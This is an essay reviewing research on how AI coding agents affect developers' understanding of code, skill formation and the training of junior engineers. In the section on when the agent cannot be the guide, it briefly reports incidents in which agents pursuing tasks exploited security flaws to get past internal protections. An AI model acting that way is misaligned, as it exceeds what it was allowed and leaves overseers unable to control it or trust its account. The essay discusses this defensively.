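*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. This is a better way to define comprehension debt than counting unread lines, because a million unread lines may not matter in a tool the team is about to delete, while one unread function that charges customers' cards could matter a great deal. How much a team uses AI is also a poor measure, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out, because someone can delegate heavily and still make the effort to understand the result.

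Teams sometimes knowingly put off understanding their code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers said they did this as long as the code worked. One said he gives bugs to AI and then runs the regression tests, which keeps the software working without anyone learning how it works.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understood code by how well they found faults in it. The 35 participants were students, academics and developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted faults in all three.

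| Code | Share of faults found | Estimated time per fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The AI saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the later search for faults, though people also missed more of them. Unfamiliar code hindered people much more than using AI did. Code an engineer has not read is unfamiliar whether an AI or a former colleague wrote it, so the experiment gives no reason to think AI-written code is harder to learn than other people's. The programs were tiny, and participants searched them soon after writing them, whereas after a year people might remember little of their own code.

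Not having written the code may be a greater handicap when an agent wrote it. For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a simple web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The agent group worked faster and more accurately but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone had to add features without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from more complete programs.

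Students who reviewed the agent's edits one file at a time showed better understanding, averaging 78% against 62% for students who let edits through automatically. But each group had only six or seven students, and even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. Reading code may therefore only partly substitute for writing it. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily help, since students who have less to correct may also learn less.

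A company could ask its engineers questions adapted from those Balepur and colleagues used, such as what a piece of code is for and what would happen if it changed. Asking about the functions whose failure would do the most harm would give a more useful figure than any count of lines of code.

### Whether anyone understood the whole system before

Defenders of code that no human has read reply that nobody fully understood large systems before AI either, and Anthropic now says much the same of Claude Code. The defenders are largely right. Microsoft, for example, says AI did not cause its email outage in November 2026.

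A team doesn't need one person who understands the whole system if someone understands each part and colleagues can phone them. The installation programmers in Naur's second case could get help from the fault-finders. If an outage involves three parts of a system and each has a 90% chance of having someone who knows it, the team can cover all three 73% of the time. If the chance for each part is 50%, that falls to 12.5%. Companies have always had some code whose authors had left, but when nobody reads new code, it can become normal for parts of a system to have no one who knows them.

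Agents also make such code easier to deal with. An engineer who inherits an abandoned program can now ask an agent about it and get answers in seconds, whereas in 2015 they had to work through it alone. Agents also make Naur's advice to discard a dead program more practical, because rewriting it costs much less. But a rewrite won't help during an outage, and the new version may omit undocumented behaviour that customers rely on.

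In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked the agent to explain the codebase had the lowest average comprehension. They may have asked because they were already confused, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless. Kalache thinks that engineers learn to handle incidents by handling them and that explanations can't replace this practice.

### When the agent cannot be the guide

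The agent may be unavailable when the team needs it. If a company has 40 serious incidents a year and its agent is down 0.5% of the time, an incident should occur while the agent is down about once in five years. This will happen more often if the agent and the company's software depend on the same cloud provider, since one failure could take out both. A second agent that runs elsewhere removes most of this risk.

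Wrong explanations are a more common danger, and engineers need some independent knowledge to recognise them. The engineer at Trail of Bits could reject Claude's plausible account of a crash because he had written the function involved. Someone who knew the program only through Claude would have had much less reason to doubt the account.

The worst case is when an attacker controls the agent or the agent itself caused the trouble. Hochstein cites incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursuing their tasks exploited unknown security flaws to get past internal protections. In either case, the team has to shut the agent out and can't rely on its account of what it did. Another company's agent could help if the team has logs that the first agent could not alter.

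Engineers can prepare for all three situations by practising. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators if that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted the training to teach general strategies. Kalache recommends simulated outages, which his employer has helped to develop. He notes that US airline captains must have training or a proficiency check every six months.

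A software team could also have its engineers resolve some routine incidents without AI. At the company with 90 routine incidents a year, resolving one in ten by hand would take 60 minutes each instead of 10, adding 7.5 hours of minor disruption a year. The practice would reduce total disruption time if it shortened each of the ten complex outages by more than 45 minutes.

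## What programmers lose when they stop writing code

Practice without AI can maintain a skill only in someone who already has it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. A company can have both problems, for example, if a senior engineer debugged her own code for ten years before agents took over and a recent graduate has never had to.

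Researchers can study never-skilling in an afternoon by having people learn something new with or without AI and then testing them. Studying deskilling requires following the same experts for months or years, so nearly all the experiments on programmers are about learning.

It also matters which skill people lose. If agents write all the code, losing the ability to write it may do little harm. The argument against code that no one reads depends on people losing the ability to debug it (find out why it fails) or to review it, which takes careful reading and a sense of what might go wrong.

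### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 people, most of them professional or freelance developers. All used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

Each person had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could read their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

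Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. It calls the AI group's score 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter lower. The paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

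Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers seemed to learn less about something new when they used AI.

The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned to debug because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. Some errors came from leaving out `await`, which makes a program wait for a slow operation to finish before it uses the result. Someone who forgets it gets a warning and has to work out what the keyword does. Most people in the AI group had code that worked the first time they ran it, so they had less reason to think about details like this. The comparison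 between types of question is weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers had not planned it and the quiz had only 14 questions.

### Asking for code or for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted people by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
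| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

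The twelve AI users who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The participants chose how to use AI, so those who asked questions may simply have been keener learners, while the group without AI included both keen and less keen learners. AI may therefore have lowered scores even among people who used it to understand the code. For example, if the keener half of the group without AI averaged 80%, then AI lowered the keen learners' scores by about 11 points.

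In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke agrees that people learn less when they hand over a whole task. But he notes that many of the AI users spent their time retyping the assistant's code, and that the rest were about 25% faster than the group without AI, so the trial is poor evidence that AI doesn't save time. He also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model when the experiment took place.

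His most interesting objection is that people who work faster can learn from more tasks:

total learning = learning per task × number of tasks

If quiz scores measured only what people learned from the task, AI users would have learned 75% as much as the others and would need to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. Agents may well raise output by more than that. But the scores also reflect prior knowledge and guessing. If everyone would have scored 30% before starting, the AI group gained 20 points and the others gained 37, so AI users would need nearly twice as many tasks. Extra tasks may also teach very little debugging if the AI keeps preventing or fixing the errors.

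### A repair without AI

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested whether beginners could repair a program they had just built. The 78 participants, whose average age was 22, were 53 students of computing or related subjects and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the toolkit the task required.

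Each person had up to 90 minutes to build a web app in which students log in, search for courses and enrol. One group of 26 wrote the app by hand, and another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. A third group used the same model but had to pass an "explanation gate", which blocked AI-written code until the person explained why it worked. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5. For scores below 3, GPT-4o asked guiding questions and the person tried again.

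Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a fault in each app and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it. The fault was a missing `await` in the enrolment code, along with the removal of the lines that undo an enrolment when the database refuses it. A student would see a course appear on their timetable, then disappear when they refreshed the page.

| Group | Average score of the finished app | Average building time | People who failed to repair it |
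| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote by hand | 65% | 88 minutes | 8 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 20 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 10 of 26 |

Unrestricted AI users had a 77% failure rate, compared with 39% for people who had to explain their code. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

The explanation gate may also have prepared people for this particular fault. Its standard question was how the code handles "state updates", meaning changes to the data behind the screen, and the fault was in that part of the app. A sample passing answer in the scoring guide describes how `await` keeps the screen consistent with the database. Explanations would probably help less with faults the questions did not cover.

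The comparison with people who wrote by hand is also uneven, because many of them had not finished the app and so had less code to search. Sankaranarayanan also calculates "epistemic debt" by subtracting each group's repair rate from its average app score, which gives 69.3 points for unrestricted AI. That figure means little, because the repair rate is a share of people and the app score is a share of passed tests.

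Even so, this is strong evidence that beginners can build a working program with AI and then be unable to repair it half an hour later. It doesn't show what happens to beginners over months of work, or to people who already know how to program.

### Other studies of learners

Some studies find no harm, and some find a gain. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies in which 1,069 students learned programming with or without AI. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g:

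g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people, and J is a small correction for studies with few participants. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 marks, a g of 0.2 is a difference of about 3 marks.

The overall effect was a gain of 0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47), so the true effect could be zero. The result depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the final test.

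| Final test | Effect of learning with AI (g) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI allowed | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| AI not allowed | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

If students who had learned with AI could also use it in an exam with a standard deviation of 15 marks, they would score about 11 marks higher than students who had learned without it. If they couldn't use it in the exam, they would score about one mark lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The average student in these courses may therefore have learned just as much with AI as without it.

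On roughly the same scale, the effect in Shen and Tamkin's trial was about −0.7. The meta-analysis doesn't include their trial or Sankaranarayanan's, because its search ended in December 2025. The setting may explain part of the difference. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis covered courses, where students have teachers, repeated exercises and a reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin's participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, and many jobs are more like that than like a course. But only four of the ten studies in the meta-analysis were true experiments, and their students ranged from middle school to university, so the average is a poor guide to what happens to professional engineers who use agents.

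A later experiment with students did find a loss. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave 55 computer science students three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it straight afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot little in between, which suggests that the ChatGPT users learned less at the start rather than forgot faster. Bergh and colleagues also cite an early study of Python beginners that found no significant difference in retention immediately or a week later.

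Programmers probably lose skills partly because they think less hard when AI writes the code. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded students' brain activity and eye movements as they programmed with and without AI. With AI, a brain signal associated with mental effort was lower during the first task, and students blinked more during the second, which can mean they were less engaged. Each sign appeared in only one task, so this evidence is weak.

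Long-term records of practice show mixed results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After the release of ChatGPT, most users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

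Yao found no clear slowdown among users who had qualified for two prestigious contests that ban AI. He suggests that these users practiced with AI's help, while the others used it instead of practicing. That is plausible, but the signs of AI use could also come from someone choosing easier problems. The shift in habits didn't closely coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

### Whether experts lose what they had

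No published study appears to have tested experienced programmers without AI, let them work with agents for months or years, and then tested them again. Maier and colleagues call for long-term research on deskilling in experienced developers.

The closest studies rely on self-reports. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time but recorded their experiences and perceptions, not their unaided skill. In a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent much less time using a debugger to run code one line at a time. They also said they reviewed fewer pull requests and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as often as before. They may be getting less practice at diagnosing bugs even though they fix as many, but the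 survey didn't test that skill.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about general problem-solving, not programming, and interprets their falling confidence as skill erosion. But confidence can fall without a loss of skill, for example when people realise they used to overrate themselves.

We have to look at other professions for tests of experts' actual performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on airline pilots who relied on automation. The pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If programmers are similar, they might still be able to write a function after years of using agents but be slower to work out why a system has failed.

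Evidence from medicine is more recent and more disputed. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and in 22.4% afterward.

Margondai and colleagues list several published objections. The patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the study included only 19 doctors. It didn't report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, so they may have been hurrying. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that the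 same class of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would depend on it.

Other evidence suggests that using AI can improve people's later work without it. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with AI. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the comparison group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either poorly or well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they first used it.

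Of these examples, the patent lawyers are the closest to programmers because they used generative AI for skilled writing. Their results are good evidence that a few months of AI assistance doesn't necessarily make experts worse. But the lawyers were still drafting, while an engineer in a dark factory neither writes nor reads the code. The older research on pilots may better indicate the risk to that engineer, because automation had taken over most of the flying.

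The missing study would give experienced engineers the same kinds of unaided debugging task every year and compare those who still write code with those who have stopped. Keeping AI out of the comparison group would be difficult. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings.

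### Whether reviewers need to write code

Many engineers expect to stop writing code but keep supervising it. Critics reply that people can't judge work they have forgotten how to do. Malouf (2026) describes his own forgetting in *Stack Underflow*. He has been coding for more than ten years and works at a large technology company, where he pastes much of his work into an AI agent. Partly for fun, he took a coding test that involved building a tree, a branching arrangement of data, in Java. He could have taught someone the solution but couldn't write it, and he gave up.

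Malouf believes he kept his high-level understanding but lost the ability to carry out the work by hand, which is the opposite of what happened to the pilots. But he tested only his ability to write code, so he doesn't know whether he has become worse at diagnosing faults. He also has no earlier score to compare with. Engineers seldom build trees from scratch in their daily work, and many had to revise for such tests long before AI could write code.

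In his essay in The New Atlantis, he argues that a manager's work is limited by their own technical knowledge. When an agent takes a wrong approach and tangles the code, an engineer who doesn't understand the code can only start again, which isn't realistic for a large company. But he expects engineers with a decade or more of experience to keep their instincts longest, and he notes that Python programmers managed well without the lower-level languages that earlier programmers had to know.

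His testimony supports the claim that people lose fluency in writing code, but it is little evidence about reviewing. There are two good reasons to think writing code helps with review. One is Nedelcu's point that engineers learn what to look for by fixing their own mistakes. The other is that people who write code use the language every day, so they can read it quickly and notice when something is unusual.

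The experiments suggest that people can learn much of this without typing the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who retyped the AI's code learned no more than people who pasted it. The five people who asked for both code and explanations averaged about 75% on the quiz, compared with 65% for the seven who wrote their own code with help on concepts. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who had to explain AI-written code repaired it almost as often as people who wrote everything by hand. The groups were small, but working out why the code works seemed to help in both experiments.

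In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, even careful reviewers of an agent's edits understood their code less well than the chatbot group did, which is slight evidence for the opposite view. Reading a finished solution may be less demanding than producing one, because a reader can follow each step without deciding what comes next.

None of these experiments tested code review. Researchers could test it by giving the same faulty pull requests to engineers with similar experience, some of whom have written code in the past year and some of whom have not. Until someone does, the claim that reviewers must keep writing code is plausible but unproven. The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that people who accept code without figuring out how it works become poor at repairing it.

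### Remedies that researchers have tested

Requiring people to explain code has the most direct support, from Sankaranarayanan's experiment. The explanations added about 16 minutes to the average building time of 48 minutes, but the work was still much faster than coding by hand. Each person had to explain code between six and seven times, for roughly two minutes each time. An engineer who merges eight pull requests a day and explains each one once would spend about 17 minutes on explanations. Large changes would take longer to explain, and at 48 changes a day even two-minute explanations would take more than an hour and a half.

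In the group that had to give explanations, 72% said the gate was annoying or an obstacle at first, but 64% of those who fixed the fault said it was the only reason they knew where to look. The explanations often failed on the first attempt, usually because people repeated the variable names or their own request without explaining why the code worked. At work, an engineer could get around the requirement by asking another AI to write the explanation. Sankaranarayanan also warns that experienced developers might gain nothing from the extra step, because they may already understand the code.

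An assistant can also give hints instead of answers. Yao summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in high-school mathematics. Students with a standard ChatGPT interface got practice grades 48% higher than students without it, but did 17% worse in exams taken without AI. A version designed to give hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam results. This is good evidence that an assistant's design matters for students. However, a company may be reluctant to use a coding agent that withholds the answer when a customer is waiting.

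There is strong evidence that beginners benefit from practicing without AI, but none for experts. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who worked without AI learned more from the same tasks. A *Nature Medicine* article described by The Next Web proposes that trainee doctors first become competent without AI, then learn when to doubt it, and only then use it under supervision. The article acknowledges that it has no direct evidence from medical training. No one has shown how much unaided practice experienced engineers would need to keep their skills, or whether an hour a week would be enough.

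Other proposals are untested. *Agents That Teach* (2026) suggests coding agents should help developers learn while they work. Goedecke thinks engineers may one day need to spend 20% of their time studying their own codebases, as doctors take courses. That is a full day of a 40-hour week, so a company would want to know that it works better than a few minutes of explanation for each change.

Chess computers can give players practice without doing their thinking for them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to choose every move. A coding agent could give engineers similar practice by planting a realistic fault in a copy of the company's software and leaving them to find it.

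## Who will be able to check the code in ten years

Companies can keep their current engineers in practice, but those engineers will eventually retire. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that a junior developer of 2025 would normally take on senior design work between 2030 and 2035. The people who could review or repair important software in ten years therefore need to begin training about now.

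### How beginners become experts

*Generative AI Is Not Going To Build Your Engineering Team For You* (Willison, 2024) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who calls software "an apprenticeship industry" where people learn mostly on the job. A beginner at an online shop might spend the first year writing tests, correcting labels and adding fields to forms. Each small task introduces another part of the system, and a senior engineer reviews the result and explains what is wrong with it. After several years, the beginner has seen enough failures to guess where the next one might be.

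An employer loses money on beginners at first, because they produce little and take up their colleagues' time. *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* gives an example in which a junior developer takes two years to become productive and 20% of juniors leave each year. After two years, 36% (1 − 0.8²) have left, and the company never recovers what it spent on them.

### Why companies would rather hire than train

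Even juniors who stay may not repay the cost of training them. Suppose a beginner earns $80,000 a year and does work worth $50,000, after subtracting the time colleagues spend helping. The company has lost $60,000 after two years. The engineer can now do work worth $150,000 a year for any employer, so a rival that paid for none of the training can offer $140,000. The first company then either loses the engineer or matches the offer, in which case it makes $10,000 a year and needs six years to recover its loss.

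The economist Gary Becker identified this problem. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem* explains that professions have got round it by giving trainees routine work that customers will pay for. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to check contracts, which pays for the training before the associate is likely to leave.

AI removes much of that routine work. If agents can do most of the beginner's tasks cheaply, the value of the beginner's work might fall from $50,000 to $20,000 a year, and the company's two-year loss would double to $120,000. Senior engineers get more done with agents. In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, both senior figures at Microsoft, describe the new incentive as "Hire seniors, automate juniors." *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) found the same pattern in interviews with 14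 South Korean engineers, with senior engineers using AI to do work that beginners used to get.

A company can sensibly stop training people as long as others continue. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) calls the likely result a coordination failure, because if every company stops, none will have trained people to hire.

AI could also make training more profitable. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Garicano and Luis Rayo in which AI raises both the floor, the value of what AI can do alone, and the ceiling, the value of what a fully trained person can do with AI. In the model, training is certain to be profitable if the ceiling is more than e (about 2.72) times the floor. If AI alone does work worth $50,000 a year, a trained engineer with AI would have to produce more than about $136,000 a year to meet that condition. Below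 that ratio, training may or may not be profitable.

*The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* is more optimistic, because AI may shorten the period in which juniors lose money for their employer. If that period fell to one year, only 20% would leave before becoming productive. But a junior can become productive without becoming an expert. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, for example, beginners couldn't repair the apps they had built with AI.

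Counting the beginners that companies hire may also miss part of the problem. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners learn by working beside experts and end up as skilled as their mentor. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but the best experts then need fewer beginners, so some beginners work for weaker mentors and later pass on weaker skills. Growth can slow even if total entry-level employment stays the same. Beginners would pay for a better mentor, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because a lender couldn't seize their skills. The opposite can also happen if automation lets the best experts run more projects and so take on more beginners in total. Evidence on where beginners have gone is still mostly anecdotal.

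### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on hiring. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of companies. The paper ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much AI could help with or take over the work, and compares employment by age before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

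Software developers are in the most exposed group. Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same companies has grown by 6 to 12%, according to payroll figures from Stanford's AI Index cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next age group and growth for everyone older.

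Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people in more and less exposed occupations at the same company in the same month, and found that employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. This comparison allows for the possibility that companies with many young programmers had a few bad years, because if a company cuts all its hiring equally, both groups shrink and the difference between them stays at zero.

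The latest update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data up to June 2026 and covers all highly exposed occupations, not just software. It puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed work. The gap, which was 15% a year earlier, arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, so the 19% measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of jobs lost (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81).

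### Other explanations for the fall

Interest rates are the leading alternative explanation for the downturn. The US central bank raised them by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, which made new projects expensive to fund. Iscenko and Millet argue in *The Trouble with Timing* (2026) that AI could not have caused a downturn that began so early. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), both work on Google's economics team and date the turning point to months before ChatGPT. Google sells AI, but their point about timing is good. The best AI systems solved only 4.4% of problems in the SWE-bench coding test in 2023, so they could hardly have replaced many programmers by then.

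Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen largely accept this about the early decline in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They report that the comparison within companies shows a significant decline only from 2024, and that earlier losses were probably due at least partly to other causes. They doubt that interest rates explain the rest, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But their data on rate sensitivity are not broken down by age, and beginners may be more sensitive than older colleagues.

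Earlier over-hiring probably played a part too. Job advertisements for US developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023 and have been largely stable since, according to The Decoder. The ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, says the recent weakness in computing, finance and professional services is consistent with a correction after the post-pandemic hiring boom. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) adds that newcomers suffer first whenever companies create few vacancies, because they have no job to stay in.

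Comparisons between companies could help separate these causes, but their results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises a US study in which companies that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with companies that didn't. In Denmark, researchers found a similar pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged AI use. Another study attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work.

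The payroll results also have weaknesses. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the comparison within companies became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

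Unemployment figures offer some reassurance, but they don't identify graduates who hoped to program and took other jobs, such as sales, where they aren't learning to debug. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that fewer young people were entering occupations exposed to AI, also without a rise in unemployment.

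Beginners who aren't hired go untrained, whatever the cause of the decline in hiring. The cause matters mainly because it affects how long the decline will last. A fall due to interest rates or over-hiring should reverse, and Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software's share of job advertisements was rising in most major economies by mid-2026. But beginners may not benefit much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports that advertisements for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped.

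### When a shortage would appear

A simple calculation shows how slowly a fall in hiring affects the number of experts. Take a country with 100,000 expert programmers, where 4% leave the profession each year and 4,000 newcomers replace them. If N is the number of experts and E is the number of newcomers who become experts each year, then

N(next year) = 0.96·N + E

With E at 4,000, the number of experts stays at 100,000. If E halves to 2,000, the number falls to about 83,000 after ten years, assuming newcomers become experts at once. If training takes eight years, the number doesn't start to fall until after year eight, because everyone who qualifies before then started before the cut. The last column of the table shows what happens if companies notice the shortage in year 10 and return to hiring 4,000 beginners a year.

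| Years after hiring halves | Experts, if training takes no time | Experts, if training takes eight years | The same, if hiring recovers in year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 86,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 83,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| 18 | 74,000 | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| 26 | 67,000 | 74,000 | 88,000 |

By the time companies have lost 4% of their experts, they can no longer prevent the loss of another 13%, because the replacements would have had to start training years earlier. Pay would rise and attract more beginners, but they would take eight years to qualify.

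Halving entry is a harsh assumption. If entry fell by 20%, closer to the drop in young developers' employment, the number of experts would eventually fall to about 93,000 after ten years of smaller intakes. That loss is modest compared with the growth in code. If every company's output rose as fast as Anthropic's did in 2026, even a country that kept all its experts would soon have too few to read the code.

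Experts who stay in their jobs but lose their skills could matter just as much. If another 2% of experts a year lost the ability to diagnose a difficult fault, and hiring stayed normal, the number of working experts would fall to about 85,000 in ten years, and the decline would start immediately rather than after eight years. Researchers have not yet measured this kind of loss, and it wouldn't appear in employment figures because these people would still be employed.

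### The compiler comparison

People who defend using code that no human has read compare AI agents to compilers. Few programmers can now read the machine code that compilers produce, and this seems to have done no harm. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of junior and senior engineers, accepts the comparison and treats AI as another layer between people and the machine. It predicts that the best future engineers will stand out by knowing when human insight matters, not by coding without AI.

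Programmers did not always trust compilers, either. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* describes a time when a programmer with a puzzling bug might suspect the compiler, and about 1% of the time the suspicion was right. One Microsoft compiler mishandled variables in a common kind of loop. Compilers became reliable enough for most people to forget about them, and agents may become that reliable too. This history also shows that most of a profession can safely lose a skill if the tool that replaces it works.

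But a compiler starts from exact instructions. If a programmer writes `total = price * 0.9`, the rules of the language determine what that means, and anyone who doubts the compiler's output can check it against those rules. An agent told to "give customers 10% off" has to decide whether the discount applies to delivery, gift cards and goods already on sale, and there is no rulebook to check its choice against. Trail of Bits gives a similar example, in which a request to "add error handling" could mean catching errors, checking inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log.

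The same request can also produce different code each time. This matters little while a team keeps the first version, but it means the team can't treat the code as disposable. Programmers can throw away machine code because they can recreate it from the source. If the shop deleted its code and asked an agent to write it again from the old requests, the new code could differ wherever those requests left something open. *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive* (2026) therefore argues that the team has to maintain the generated code, and that the requests are more like office messages than source code. An exact specification of the kind used in formal proof would make agents more like compilers, but someone would still have to check the specification.

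Compilers are also easier to trust because so many people use the same ones. A bug in a popular compiler affects thousands of programs, so someone is likely to report it, and one repair fixes it for everybody. If an agent misunderstands a shop's discount rules, the fault exists only in that shop's software.

Some people can still read machine code, including those who maintain compilers. A few specialists are enough because nearly everyone relies on the same small set of compilers. The comparison with compilers is a good argument that most programmers could stop reading code if agents became reliable enough, but it doesn't support letting the skill die out.

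### A trained reserve

Agents may improve so quickly that the lost skills don't matter. A programmer who starts work in 2026 and needs eight years of training won't be an expert until 2034, while the best models' scores on SWE-bench Verified nearly tripled in two years. Even if progress slowed considerably, the agents of 2034 might find faults that no person could. Training thousands of people to check the agents' work would then waste those people's time.

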